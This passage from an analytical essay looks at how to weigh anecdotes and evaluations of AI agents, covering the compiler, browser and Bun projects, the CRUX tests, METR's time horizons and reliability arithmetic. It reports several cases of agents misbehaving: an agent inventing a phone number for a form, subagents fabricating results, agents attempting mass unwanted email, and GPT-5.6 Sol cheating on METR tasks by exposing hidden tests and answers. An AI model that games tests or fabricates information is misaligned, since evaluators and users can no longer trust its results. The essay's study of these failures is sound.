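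Carlini's account also shows how much an expert contributed, although the agents wrote the compiler. He put most of his effort into tests and other feedback for them. When they started trying to compile Linux, for example, all 16 got stuck on the same bug and overwrote each other's fixes. He then wrote a test that compiled most of Linux with GCC and a random selection of files with the new compiler, so that each agent could find and fix different bugs.

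Carlini had given the same project to earlier models. Those before Opus 4.5 could barely produce a working compiler, and Opus 4.5 produced one that passed large test suites but couldn't compile any large real program. This comparison is better evidence of progress than a single success with the latest model, though some of the improvement may have come from him getting better at setting up the project.

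Chris Lattner, who created the compiler software LLVM, read the code and its history. Lattner (2026), *The Claude C Compiler*, calls the project a milestone and compares the result to what a strong team of undergraduates might build early in a project. He found nothing new in the design, and some choices seemed to him to serve the tests rather than the compiler's general usefulness. He concluded that it would not work well on programs far outside its test suite, and thought the public list of bugs confirmed this. The 99% pass rate was accurate, but it was a poor guide to how the compiler would perform on other programs.

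Lattner and Carlini also describe the compiler's origins differently. Carlini calls it a "clean-room" implementation because the agents had no internet access. Lattner points out that the model had learned from the code of GCC and LLVM, and he thinks it effectively translated large parts of them into Rust, the new compiler's language. He doesn't object, since he also learned from GCC when he built a compiler. But because the model had existing compilers to learn from, its compiler is much weaker evidence that agents could write a large program of a kind that doesn't exist yet.

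### Cursor's browser

In January 2026, Michael Truell, chief executive of the coding company Cursor, posted that a swarm of AI agents running for a week without human intervention had built a web browser that "kind of works". The post got more than 6 million views (Goldman, 2026, *Cursor used a swarm of AI agents powered by OpenAI*). Cursor published over a million lines of code, but at first it gave no instructions for turning them into a program.

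A programmer who writes as embedding-shapes tried to compile Cursor's browser and got 34 errors. In *Cursor's latest "browser experiment" implied success without evidence* (2026), the programmer reports checking the last 100 commits (saved changes to the code) without finding one that compiled cleanly. The programmer suggests that the browser had probably never worked.

That conclusion was too strong. Three days later, Willison followed instructions that Cursor had since added and got a working browser (*Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, 2026). He could read both Google's homepage and his own site in it, despite a huge plus sign near Google's search button and some faulty quotation marks on his site. He took the obvious glitches as a sign that the agents had not simply put a new window around an existing browser engine. His test doesn't show that the agents had produced a working version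 by themselves when Truell posted, because Cursor had repaired the project in between.

Wilson Lin, the engineer in charge, explained some of the errors in an interview, which Willison summarises in *Wilson Lin on FastRender* (2026). At the peak, about 2,000 agents worked at once. Requiring every commit to compile would have slowed them all down, so Lin let them introduce small errors that other agents usually fixed a few commits later. The project had nearly 30,000 commits by then, and embedding-shapes tested 100 of them, about 0.3%, so an earlier version may well have compiled. But Cursor had invited people to inspect a product without giving them a version that ran.

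The interview also qualified the claim that the agents had built the browser from scratch. They had used an existing library to position some parts of a page, and one agent had added an existing JavaScript engine because other agents had not finished theirs. JavaScript, which most modern websites need, was switched off. Lin had never told the agents how much to write themselves. The blogger Stefan Todoran, whom Software Improvement Group quotes, found in the agents' planning documents that they had also used two existing open-source browsers as guides, which nobody could have learned from looking at the browser window.

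Embedding-shapes then tried the same task alone, directing a single agent, and produced a simple browser in three days. It has 20,000 lines of code, compared with about 1.6 million in Cursor's version, and uses no borrowed Rust libraries, though it relies on the operating system to draw images and text. Willison (2026) opened his own site in it and reports in *One Human + One Agent = One Browser From Scratch* that the page looked right apart from one missing image.

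This second browser supports Truell's claim about capability, and it comes from someone who was infuriated by the publicity around the first. It also weakens the case for swarms, since one agent with a skilled person got a fairly similar result. The comparison is rough, because nobody tested both browsers on the same long list of pages, and Lin says he aimed to study how thousands of agents work together rather than to make a usable browser.

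### A rewrite that few users noticed

Jarred Sumner's claim about Bun held up better. Sumner had written Bun, a set of tools for running and testing JavaScript programs, in the programming language Zig. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how he used AI to translate it into Rust. He discloses that Anthropic bought Bun in December 2025, that he works there, and that he used a pre-release version of its model Claude Fable 5.

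Agents working in parallel translated 535,496 lines of Zig into Rust in about two days, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* Two AI reviewers, instructed to look for faults, checked each commit. After the translation, none of the code compiled, and Claude needed about 12 more hours to fix some 1,600 errors.

The job took 11 days. Sumner, quoted in Willison (2026), says he spent most of that time reading the agents' output, looking for bugs and having Claude adjust the process. He didn't expect it to work until the new code passed a large share of Bun's tests, which make about a million checks and don't depend on the language Bun is written in.

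Sumner also wrote that Claude Code had been using the Rust version since 17 June, that it started 10% faster on Linux, and that otherwise "barely anyone noticed". Willison (2026) tested the first claim by searching the copy of Claude Code on his own computer. It contained Bun 1.4.0, although the latest public release was 1.3.14. He also found the names of 563 Rust files in it. He concluded that millions of devices were already running the translated code.

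This is good evidence that the program works, because faults in it would have disrupted one of Anthropic's main products. It is weaker evidence of how much time AI saved, since nobody translated Bun by hand for comparison. The job was also unusually easy to check, because the agents had a complete working version to copy and a million checks that showed where they had gone wrong. Sumner's report is therefore much more useful to a company moving well-tested software to another language than to one designing a new product.

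### What an open-world evaluation is

Carlini's compiler and Cursor's browser are both examples of what Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, call open-world evaluations. These are documented tests of an AI agent on one or a few long, realistic tasks, which people judge by looking closely at what the agent did. They differ from ordinary benchmarks along five dimensions:

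1. Openness: the agent works with real users, services or websites.
2. Complexity and duration: the task would take a person days or weeks and has many steps that depend on each other.
3. Number of tasks: there are few enough to examine each one closely.
4. Human intervention: people may help with obstacles that have nothing to do with the ability under test.
5. Method of evaluation: the main evidence is a close reading of the logs and not a single score.

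A test doesn't need all five. Carlini's agents worked without internet access, but the project still counts because it was one long task with human help and a detailed account of the result. Anthropic's use of agents to find security holes in the Firefox browser was real work, but it doesn't automatically count because the aim was to fix Firefox, not to study the agents.

Kapoor and colleagues think that benchmarks can mislead in both directions. A benchmark needs tasks that a computer can grade, and AI companies can train models on very similar tasks, so a high score may not carry over to other work. Test questions also leak into training data. A model that always guesses will do better on a multiple-choice medical exam than one that admits uncertainty, but a doctor would be worse off relying on the model that guesses.

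Benchmarks can also make agents look less capable than they are. An agent might fail because of a CAPTCHA or an hourly limit on requests, and with hundreds of tasks, nobody can step in each time this happens. Nobody can spend $20,000 on each task either, so benchmark tasks tend to be short and cheap. Benchmarks also usually report an average, whereas a government preparing for new risks may need to know the best an agent can do with generous resources.

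### Forty-five minutes to build an app

Kapoor and colleagues started a project called CRUX to run open-world evaluations regularly. For the first one, they asked an agent to create a simple iPhone app and get it into Apple's App Store. They were more interested in the paperwork than in the programming. The agent had to obtain certificates, publish a privacy policy and fill in Apple's forms, among other things.

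The researchers used Claude Opus 4.6 with OpenClaw, a program that lets a model control a computer. The agent had its own virtual Mac, an email account and an Apple developer account. They told it that it was being evaluated and that they would count any avoidable requests for help. Setup took about eight hours of human work and $50, and two practice runs revealed bugs in the setup.

The agent took about 45 minutes to build a breathing-exercise app, publish a privacy policy, complete the forms and submit the app. Apple approved it ten days later. The total cost was about $1,000, of which $25 went on building and submitting the app and $975 on checking whether Apple had replied. Partway through the wait, without being told to, the agent passed the checking to subagents (further copies of the model) and kept shorter notes, which cut the cost from $35 an hour to $3. At $35 an hour, ten days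 of waiting would have cost $8,400.

People had to intervene five times. Four were unavoidable, either because Apple requires a person for some steps, such as approving the release, or because OpenClaw crashed. The fifth was the agent's fault, because it lost track of where it had stored its login details. It asked for help, and after people responded, it found a key that worked.

The logs showed that when a form asked for a phone number, the agent made one up from a range reserved for fiction. Neither the app nor Apple's decision would have revealed this. The agent had asked for help with the login details but not with the phone number. Kapoor and colleagues suspect that counting its requests for help may have encouraged it to invent the number.

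The approved app also has a sound switch that does nothing and an App Store picture with visible formatting errors, so Apple's approval is a low bar for quality. Because Apple raised no serious objections, the test could not show how the agent would have handled a rejection.

Accurate posts about this test could have given very different impressions. An enthusiastic one could have said that AI built an iPhone app and submitted it to Apple in 45 minutes for $25, while a sceptical one could have said that AI spent nearly $1,000 refreshing a web page, gave Apple a false phone number and shipped a broken switch. The full account supports a conclusion between the two, that an agent could already do nearly all the work of publishing a simple app. This finding led Kapoor and colleagues to warn Apple, four weeks before they published, that agents might soon submit apps in large numbers.

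### Limits of a single close look

Open-world evaluations have several weaknesses, most of which anecdotes share. People can rarely repeat them exactly, and two groups trying to run the same test may get results they can't compare. One agent may do better than another by luck, so a single run of each isn't enough to rank them. A single success is also weak evidence of reliability, so Kapoor and colleagues recommend reporting success rates at a stated cost where people can afford to collect them.

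Judging the result often takes an expert, and it can be hard to separate the agent's work from the helper's. Even classifying the OpenClaw crash as somebody else's fault was a judgement call. The logs of a long run may contain hundreds of millions of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), so the people who read them will miss things. The internet also changes, so an agent that repeats the app test next year may find the published account of the first test and follow it.

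### Six questions for any anecdote

Kapoor and colleagues end with six recommendations for people who run such tests. Readers can turn them into questions about any striking report:

1. What exactly does the success show? Enthusiasts compared Carlini's compiler with what earlier AI could do and were impressed. Critics compared it with professional compilers and were not. They agreed about most of the facts, so it helps if an author says which comparison they have in mind.
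2. Who stepped in, when and why? Knuth's report on the cycles problem answers this well, since it mentions the help that Stappers gave.
3. Can anyone else see what the AI did? If the author publishes the logs or the history of the code, readers can look for things that the author overlooked or left out, as Todoran did with the planning documents.
4. Was anyone watching while it worked? In AI Village, a project in which agents pursue goals together, agents tried to send hundreds of unwanted emails. Someone who leaves the computer for four hours, as Shumer says he does, might not notice something like this until later.
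5. What happened in the practice runs? An author may have spent weeks improving the instructions before the success that they describe. A colleague who copies only the final step will probably do worse.
6. What did it cost? The answer should include failed attempts and people's time as well as the bill for the AI.

Shumer's essay partly answers the first two questions and barely addresses the rest. Each missing answer leaves open another explanation of the success, so readers should be more cautious about repeating the report, though the gaps don't make it false. Almost every published open-world evaluation that Kapoor and colleagues surveyed also lacked at least one of four things: a clear statement of what it measured, a record of human help, public logs, or an account of the cost alongside the result.

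### When the original researchers grade the work

The App Store test had an obvious measure of success, because Apple either approves an app or doesn't. Research is harder to judge. Some developers have submitted AI-written papers to conferences and announced the acceptances. If they don't mention the rejections, relying on these announcements has the same problem as counting success stories online.

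Acceptance is also partly luck. NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, has twice had two separate committees review the same papers. The committees disagreed about roughly a quarter of them, and another committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. So a single acceptance is weaker evidence of good research than it seems, even when nobody hides the failures.

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tried another method in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, as part of CRUX. They gave an agent the main research question from each of two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS. Researchers who had written those papers then graded what the agent wrote. The agent couldn't have found the answers online or learned them in training, and the graders had spent months on the same question.

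One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was about how to detect when a model that works with tables receives data that differs in character from the data it learned from. For each question, Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 for its own running costs, and further credit for experiments on rented processors.

The agents did all of the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty machines, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. People patched one bug in OpenClaw, extended the deadline by a day and asked for clearer writing, but they didn't help with the research. Before the test, nine of the 11 collaborators who answered a question about this had expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't resolve, but they were wrong about the engineering.

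The original researchers nevertheless rejected both papers. On a scale from 1 (strong reject) to 6 (strong accept), they gave the personas paper 2 and the data paper 1. Viet Nguyen, who graded the data paper, objected that the agent had tested a few signals without success and then concluded that no useful signal existed. David Africa found the choice of experiments in the personas paper "bizarre". Both graders found some minor results interesting and thought the agents' initial ideas resembled their own early approaches.

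### Where the research went wrong

Kirgis and colleagues read the logs to find out why good ideas had turned into bad papers, and identified five recurring failures.

The agents had poor judgement about what counts as publishable research. They tested ideas on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets and treated weak negative results as discoveries. The personas agent had planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five.

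The agents also didn't respond creatively to criticism. Each could ask for reviews from a separate copy of the model, which never recommended acceptance and raised many of the same objections as the human graders. In response, the agents mostly added caveats and narrowed their claims. One outside reviewing tool recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents cited its verdict in their final reports, the same mistake people make when they quote only their most favourable reviewer.

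They also stuck with approaches that weren't working. The agent on the data question ruled out six ideas within 14 hours. It had about 110 hours left before its original deadline but never went back to look for a seventh.

They managed their resources badly. Both left more than half of their $3,000 unspent, and one declared its paper complete seven hours before the deadline, although its own reviewer had just rejected the paper again.

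Finally, they lost track of their instructions. Both papers ran onto a tenth page despite the nine-page limit, which would have been enough for NeurIPS to reject them without review.

The logs contained five cases in which subagents made up or misrepresented results, and the main agent caught all five. Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents had hidden or distorted experiments to make their papers look stronger. The agents dropped their most marketable claims when the evidence contradicted them.

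Kirgis and colleagues repeated the data question with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and its coding program, Codex, to see whether OpenClaw or Claude had caused the failures. This agent spent its whole $3,000 in just over two days, leaving nearly 100 hours unused. It found a real dataset that had changed over time, whereas Claude had relied mostly on artificial changes. But its experiments were also too small, and it made no new contribution. The similar outcome makes it less likely that one faulty tool explains the failures.

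The evidence is still thin. There were only two questions, and both graders knew that AI had written the papers. Both had also already chosen their own way of answering. The agents had to hand in a paper and couldn't just report that they had failed, which may have pushed them towards writing up negative results. They had six days for work that had taken people months, though they didn't use all their time and money. Some of the lead researchers are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace, which they disclose. Their collaborators, some of whom have different views, still disagree about whether the failures come from a lack of creativity, poor judgement or a habit of sticking with early conclusions.

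Someone who watched one of these agents repair a cluster of machines and run experiments overnight could have written an accurate and very impressive testimonial, but readers would be wrong to infer from it that the agent could do the research. Knuth's cycles problem came with a test that a computer could run, so Claude could tell when it had found an answer. The two NeurIPS questions had no such test, so the agents had to judge for themselves whether they had made progress.

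Kirgis and colleagues planned to repeat the experiment on a larger set of papers with GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5. Anthropic restricts what Fable 5 can do in advanced AI research, so a poor result could be due to the restrictions. The researchers were therefore also asking Anthropic for fuller access.

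## How far is a successful demonstration from reliable work?

Careful checking can establish that an AI agent did a job once. Anyone who wants to hand over such jobs also needs to know how often the agent will succeed and how much harm its failures will do.

### Twenty steps in a row

Suppose a job has 20 steps that all have to go right, and an agent gets each step right with probability p, regardless of how the other steps went. The agent completes the whole job with probability p²⁰, which is much lower than p.

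| Success on each step | Success on 20 steps | Success on 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 12% | 0.003% |
| 95% | 36% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 82% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 98% | 90% |

Someone who watches an agent demonstrate a single step with a 95% success rate will nearly always see it succeed, and may be surprised that the agent fails almost two in three 20-step jobs. If its success rate per step rises to 99%, the agent looks about the same on any one step but completes more than twice as many of these jobs. This may partly explain why users like Shumer describe a sudden change within a couple of months.

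The steps of real work aren't independent, though, because agents can notice mistakes and repair them. If an agent gets 5% of steps wrong but repairs four out of five of those mistakes before they do harm, only 1% of steps stay wrong, and its chance of getting the whole job right rises from 36% to 82%. Repair is easiest when something points to the mistake. Claude could repair Bun's translated code, for example, because the compiler listed the errors.

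Dependence between steps can also do harm. The NeurIPS agent that stopped looking for ideas too early then did a lot of competent work on a paper with little to report.

### The same model at 50% and at 80%

Requiring a higher success rate makes a model's time horizon much shorter. METR estimated Claude Mythos Preview's 50% horizon at 16 hours or more and its 80% horizon at 3 hours and 6 minutes. For an employer who can accept one failure in five, the three-hour figure is the relevant one.

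Few employers would accept one failure in five from a member of staff. METR's curve has roughly this form, where b controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer:

success rate = 1 ÷ (1 + (task length ÷ 50% horizon)^b)

If the 50% horizon is exactly 16 hours, the two figures for Mythos Preview give a b of about 0.84. The same curve would put the 95% horizon at about half an hour and the 99% horizon at about four minutes. These extrapolations are rough, since a few badly written tasks in the test would distort them, but they show how quickly the horizon shrinks as the required success rate rises.

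If the chance of a fatal mistake were the same in every hour of a task, a model that succeeds on 80% of three-hour tasks would succeed on only about 32% of 16-hour tasks. METR's estimate is 50%, so long tasks go better than a constant hourly risk would predict. This may be because agents repair their mistakes, or because some tasks are hard for the model for reasons unrelated to their length.

For real work inside AI companies, Naam calculates that models succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take people about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure includes his upward adjustment for ambiguous or impossible tasks. By his estimate, benchmarks imply task lengths 41 times as long as Google's figure and 33 times as long as OpenAI's. Part of the gap arises because METR times skilled programmers in general, while a specialist who knows the project can be up to ten times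 as fast. Correcting for a tenfold difference in speed would still leave a three- or fourfold gap.

### When the model cheats

The horizon also depends on what counts as success. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and caught it cheating more often than any other public model it had tested with the same software. METR defines cheating as exploiting faults in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. On one task the model revealed the secret tests by hiding code in an early submission, and on another it extracted hidden source code containing the expected answer.

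| How METR counts cheating | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure (its usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all (it drops those attempts) | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | over 270 hours | none given |

Dropping the attempts left METR with no data for several of the longest tasks, so the upper end of that interval is more than five working years. METR doesn't regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement. OpenAI had the right to review the post before publication, but METR reports that the review changed none of its conclusions.

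People who write testimonials face the same question, usually without knowing it. A user who asks for a program that passes certain tests, and sees it pass them, will report a success even if the model cheated, which she could discover only by reading the code.

In November, METR published a further update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which also described those capabilities as getting harder to measure. The researchers added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review. Some abilities were still growing exponentially, but models did worse on tasks that need judgement than on coding. For example, when METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its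 staff found none of the designs useful.

### Success at least once and success every time

An agent that succeeds on 80% of independent attempts has a 99.97% chance of getting at least one of five attempts right (1 − 0.2⁵), but only a 33% chance of getting all five right (0.8⁵). Researchers call the first measure pass@k and the second pass^k, where k is the number of attempts. A staged demonstration resembles pass@k, because the presenter can show the best take. A company that lets an agent handle refunds needs something closer to pass^k, because the agent gets only one attempt at each customer's refund.

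An 80% success rate could also mean that the agent always solves four tasks out of five and never solves the fifth. If it attempted a randomly chosen task five times, the chance of at least one success and the chance of five successes would both be 80%. Testers have to give the agent the same tasks repeatedly to find out whether it fails only on particular tasks.

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, the oldest from early 2024 and the newest from mid-2026. They used 165 tasks for a general assistant, such as finding facts on the web and working with files, and 26 customer service tasks for an imaginary airline. (The airline set originally had 50 tasks, but 24 contained errors.) Each model attempted every task five times. The researchers also reworded the instructions without changing their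 meaning, made tools fail at random and changed the format of the data.

They measured consistency with this formula, where p is the share of the five attempts that succeeded on a given task:

consistency = average of (2p − 1)² over all tasks

A task scores 1 if the agent solves it every time or never solves it. It scores 0.36 if the agent solves it four times out of five, and 0.04 if the agent solves it three times out of five.

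All the models had fairly low consistency. An overall score, which also measures how well models handle changed conditions and identify answers that are likely to be wrong, improved only slightly over 24 months of new models. It improved moderately on the airline tasks and barely improved on the others. Most models performed well when a tool failed, but many did worse when somebody rephrased the request. Recent models broke the airline's rules less often, and the most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount.

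Rabanser and colleagues deliberately separated reliability from the success rate, so small gains in their score are compatible with newer agents failing much less often than those of 2024. The consistency formula gives consistent failure a high score. A model that fails all five attempts at a task scores 1, while a successor that solves it three times out of five scores 0.04, even though most employers would prefer the successor. Rabanser and colleagues also used only two sets of tasks and one software set-up for each, and they acknowledge that other set-ups might give different results.

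### When delegating saves time

An agent can be unreliable and still useful. Suppose a person needs T hours to do a task herself. If she delegates it, setting up the agent and reviewing its work takes her r hours, and it succeeds with probability p. If it fails, she notices and does the task herself from scratch. Her expected time is

r + (1 − p)T

This is less than T when

r < pT

The right-hand side is the work she can expect to avoid. Suppose the task takes her four hours, and set-up and review take one. With an agent that succeeds 80% of the time, her expected time is 1 + 0.2 × 4 = 1.8 hours, so delegating saves 2.2 hours. With an agent that succeeds 20% of the time, her expected time is 1 + 0.8 × 4 = 4.2 hours, so delegating loses her 12 minutes. She breaks even if the agent succeeds 25% of the time.

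Whenever either agent succeeds, she finishes a four-hour task in one hour and can truthfully post that AI made her four times as fast. With the weaker agent, she could write that post after one task in five, even though she loses time on average.

The formula assumes that she catches every failure. Suppose she misses a share m of them, and each one she misses later costs C hours, including the time needed to redo the work. Delegating then pays when

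r < pT − (1 − p) × m × (C − T)

Suppose she uses the agent that succeeds 80% of the time and misses a quarter of its failures, so that 5% of tasks end in an undetected failure. If each undetected failure adds 20 hours of work, her expected time per task is 1 + 0.15 × 4 + 0.05 × 20 = 2.6 hours, and delegating still saves 1.4 hours. If each adds 48 hours, delegating saves no time. A wrong figure in a published financial report could add far more than that.

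If she would make an equally serious and hard-to-spot mistake in 5% of tasks by hand, the risks roughly cancel out and the simpler formula works well again.

As agents improve, people may also check them less. The programmer friend Marcus quotes thinks systems become more dangerous as they get closer to looking right, because people relax and trust them. Suppose an agent's success rate rises from 80% to 90%, and its user, now less careful, misses 60% of its failures instead of 25%. Undetected failures then rise from 5% to 6% of tasks, even though the agent makes half as many mistakes.

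Failed attempts are often worth keeping, which strengthens the case for delegating. If the agent that succeeds 20% of the time fails but leaves a draft that takes two hours to fix, the expected time falls to 1 + 0.8 × 2 = 2.6 hours, and the agent becomes worth using.

### Would the maintainers accept the code?

Software provides unusually good evidence of how often work that looks finished is acceptable to the people who have to maintain it. *SWE-bench Verified* is a benchmark of 500 problems from real open-source projects. An automatic grader accepts a solution if it passes the project's tests. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers, who decide what goes into such projects, reviewed 296 AI pull requests without knowing who had written them.

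The maintainers also reviewed 47 human solutions that their projects had already accepted, and approved only 68% of them. Maintainers evidently often disagree, so METR rescaled the scores to treat 68% approval as 100%. Even after this adjustment, the models scored on average 24 percentage points lower with the maintainers than with the automatic grader. Roughly half of the AI solutions that passed the tests were not good enough to merge. Some only ignored the project's style, but others failed to solve the problem or broke something else.

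This doesn't show that the models couldn't do the work. They had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human contributor can usually respond to a reviewer's comments. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, so the figure may be out of date. Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* points out that programmers write many tests to check one particular solution, so they may reject a different one that works. METR found only one such case among the 27 problems it checked.

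Acceptance rates in real projects are harder to interpret. *Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?* (2026) examined changes to files that set up servers and networks. Projects merged 87.4% of the pull requests that agents wrote without disclosure, and 78.9% of those by humans. But within the same project, the agents' pull requests were 4 percentage points less likely to be merged. The agents' overall rate was higher because they did more of their work in projects that accept almost everything.

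*Merged, Not Measured* (2026) studied agents' attempts to make programs run faster. Projects that had never received a pull request from the agent accepted 37% of these fixes, while those that had already merged 20 or more accepted 70%. In projects that accepted more than 91% of agents' work, 96% of the fixes by OpenAI's Codex were merged, and 97% of those had not been reviewed by anyone except the person who submitted them. A merge without review is very little evidence that the code is right, although the projects' owners may have learned to trust a good agent.

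Rejections aren't always the agent's fault. Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026) read 717 pull requests by agents for *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* Of the rejected ones, 35.7% were clear failures by the agent, 31.2% were rejected because of the project's way of working, and 33.1% had no visible reason. Reviewers also helped with 15.4% of the successful ones, by giving feedback or changing the code themselves.

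In *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026), projects merged between 64% and 68% of agents' pull requests, depending on the stage of development. If about a third are not merged and 36% of those are clear failures, the agent visibly failed in only about 12% of all pull requests. This is a rough guess because the two studies used different samples, and it leaves out bad code that nobody noticed.

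### Paid projects from start to finish

For other kinds of work, the Remote Labor Index has tested agents on 240 projects that freelancers had done for pay, including architectural drawings, advertisements, data analysis and web apps. The median project took the freelancer 11.5 hours and cost $200, according to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*. Human judges compare the agent's work with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's work as at least as good.

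When the index came out, the best agent reached this standard on 2.5% of projects. In the newest results, GPT-5.5 reaches it on 6.3%, Claude Opus 4.8 on 8.3% and Claude Fable 5 on 15.8%. With 240 projects, the margin of error puts the last figure between about 12% and 21%. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the top score more than quadrupled in under eight months. Some of that progress may come from a better set-up. The newer agents could operate ordinary desktop programs, had a second agent criticising their work, and could spend $50 per project ($150 for Fable 5), up from $30.

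In the delegation formula, pT for the median project is 0.158 × 11.5 hours, or about 1.8 hours. A freelancer would save time by trying Fable 5 first only if she could brief it and check its work in less than that. With GPT-5.5, the limit would be about 43 minutes. The calculation assumes that she has to start again after a failure, although she could sometimes use part of what the agent made.

Checking an AI's work can be difficult. In one project, GPT-5.5 was asked for a floor plan, a 3D model and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. It delivered a good-looking picture that came from an image generator, but its 3D model was crude and misshapen. Anyone who saw only the picture in a post would have been impressed.

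Success did not become less likely as projects got longer, so the Center for AI Safety does not calculate time horizons from these results. Agents took minutes to finish some digital art and coding work that would take a person hours, but they couldn't transcribe music, which a skilled person does quickly. METR's measure relies on longer tasks being harder, so it may suit software but not freelance work in general.

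Scale Labs lists no scores for GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5, but other tests of professional work include them. Astra has the best result that Snorkel AI lists for building financial models in spreadsheets, at 15.8%. For answering questions from complicated workbooks, Surge AI's *DAYJOB* page lists scores of 38.3% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 30.3% for Opus 5.5 and 22.9% for Astra. These results show that the newest models still fail at most of the harder spreadsheet tasks. They don't estimate how often the models succeed in an ordinary office, because both companies do business with AI developers and test designers tend to pick tasks that current models find hard.

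A high benchmark score wouldn't be enough to show that AI can do the work reliably either. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, reviewed the Remote Labor Index and two similar benchmarks. They expect progress on these benchmarks to accompany real usefulness, but note that the tasks are well defined and fairly self-contained. In practice, an architect also has to find out what the client wants.

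### Reliability can improve, and people can buy it

AI's success rates are rising on long tasks as well as on others. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) collected more than 60,000 judgements by experienced workers on AI's performance at over 6,000 written tasks. It found that AI mostly improved continuously at many tasks at once, with little sign of sudden mastery of a narrow set.

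METR's figures allow a rough estimate of how quickly reliability could improve. Suppose Mythos Preview succeeds on half of all 16-hour tasks, later models follow a curve of the same shape, and horizons double every four months. The success rate on 16-hour tasks would then reach 71% after six months, 80% after nine or ten months and 95% after 20. That would be very fast progress, but even on these favourable assumptions, the six-month rate is well short of the near-perfect work that Shumer told readers to expect by then.

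Users can often get more from current models by letting them try again. The agent that succeeds 20% of the time added an average of 12 minutes to its user's four-hour task. If a computer can check the results automatically and she allows up to ten independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is 89%. If set-up and a final review still take her an hour, her expected time falls from 4.2 hours to about 1.4.

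Repeated attempts only help if the agent's failures vary from one attempt to the next. If it succeeds 20% of the time because it can always do one task in five and never the others, ten attempts at a task are no better than one. The inconsistency that Rabanser and colleagues found is therefore useful to someone with a good automatic check, though it is a serious fault in an agent that works unattended.

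The check also has to be accurate. Suppose it passes every correct result and 10% of wrong ones. If 20 of the agent's 100 attempts are correct, all 20 pass, along with eight of the 80 wrong ones. So about 29% of the results that pass are wrong, and more attempts don't lower that share.

Real checks can be much worse. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge for the freelance projects and adjusted it to match human verdicts on older models' work. The judge approved 18.8% of Opus 4.8's work, while people approved 8.3%. Even if the judge approved everything that people approved, more than half of its approvals were wrong. It still ranked the models in nearly the right order, so it is useful for comparing them but not for deciding what to send to a client.

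Retries also cost money. METR's "expenditure horizon" is the amount of spending beyond which an agent becomes more expensive than a human at the same problem. DeepLearning.AI's newsletter *Claude Opus 5 is a workhorse* describes a test on a public contest to speed up the training of a small language model, where people had been finding improvements of about 1% at an estimated cost of $2,500 each. Extra money helped only the more capable models. With up to $10,000 to spend, GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 made no real progress, but GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 found improvements of 1% to 1.5% and had expenditure horizons in the low thousands of dollars.

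### Which work can tolerate failure

Agents are most useful for work where one success is enough and easy to recognise, such as looking for a mathematical construction, a security hole or a way to make a program faster. Failed attempts use up only money and computer time, so the relevant figure is the total cost of getting one success. An impressive anecdote about such work is a fairly good guide to how valuable agents are for it, if the author counts the cost of every attempt.

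Charts, first drafts and small apps for personal use are also good candidates for delegation, because the user can see most faults at once and the rest do little harm. Delegating makes sense whenever r is less than pT, which may be true even if the agent usually fails. Shumer's apps seem to belong in this group, at least while only he depends on them.

Legal briefs, unfamiliar data analyses and research are harder to delegate, because a careful review can take nearly as long as the work. If a task takes four hours by hand, and set-up and review take three, the agent has to succeed more than 75% of the time to save any time. Errors that the review misses raise the required success rate further. A lawyer who skips the review will seem to save a lot of time, but whoever discovers a mistake later will have to deal with it.

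Work that nobody checks needs the highest reliability. An agent that handles 1,000 refunds a day and gets 99% right makes ten mistakes a day, and nobody sees them before the money leaves the account. Rabanser and colleagues note that an agent with a 90% success rate may be a useful assistant but unacceptable when working without supervision if it fails unpredictably.

It would help if the agent could recognise the cases it is likely to get wrong. Suppose it gets 90 of 100 cases right and passes the 20 it is least sure about to a person. If those 20 include eight of its ten mistakes, it makes two mistakes in the 80 cases it keeps, a success rate of 97.5%. If its confidence is unrelated to its accuracy, the 20 will include about two of the ten mistakes, and the success rate on the rest will still be about 90%. Newer models are better at recognising their likely mistakes on the airline tasks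 but not on the general assistant tasks, so a company would have to test this ability on its own cases first.

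## Do individual gains change how fast organisations work?

Suppose an agent is reliable enough for its job and lets a programmer write code ten times as fast. Her company still won't deliver software ten times as fast, because somebody has to decide what to build, and other people have to review, test, approve and release it before customers can use it.

### Amdahl's law

In 1967 the computer architect Gene Amdahl explained why speeding up one part of a calculation does so little for the whole. The same arithmetic, which engineers call Amdahl's law, applies to a project. Let f be the share of the total time that goes on the part AI speeds up, and let s be the speed uplift on that part. If the project used to take one unit of time, the rest of it still takes 1 − f, and the faster part now takes f/s. So

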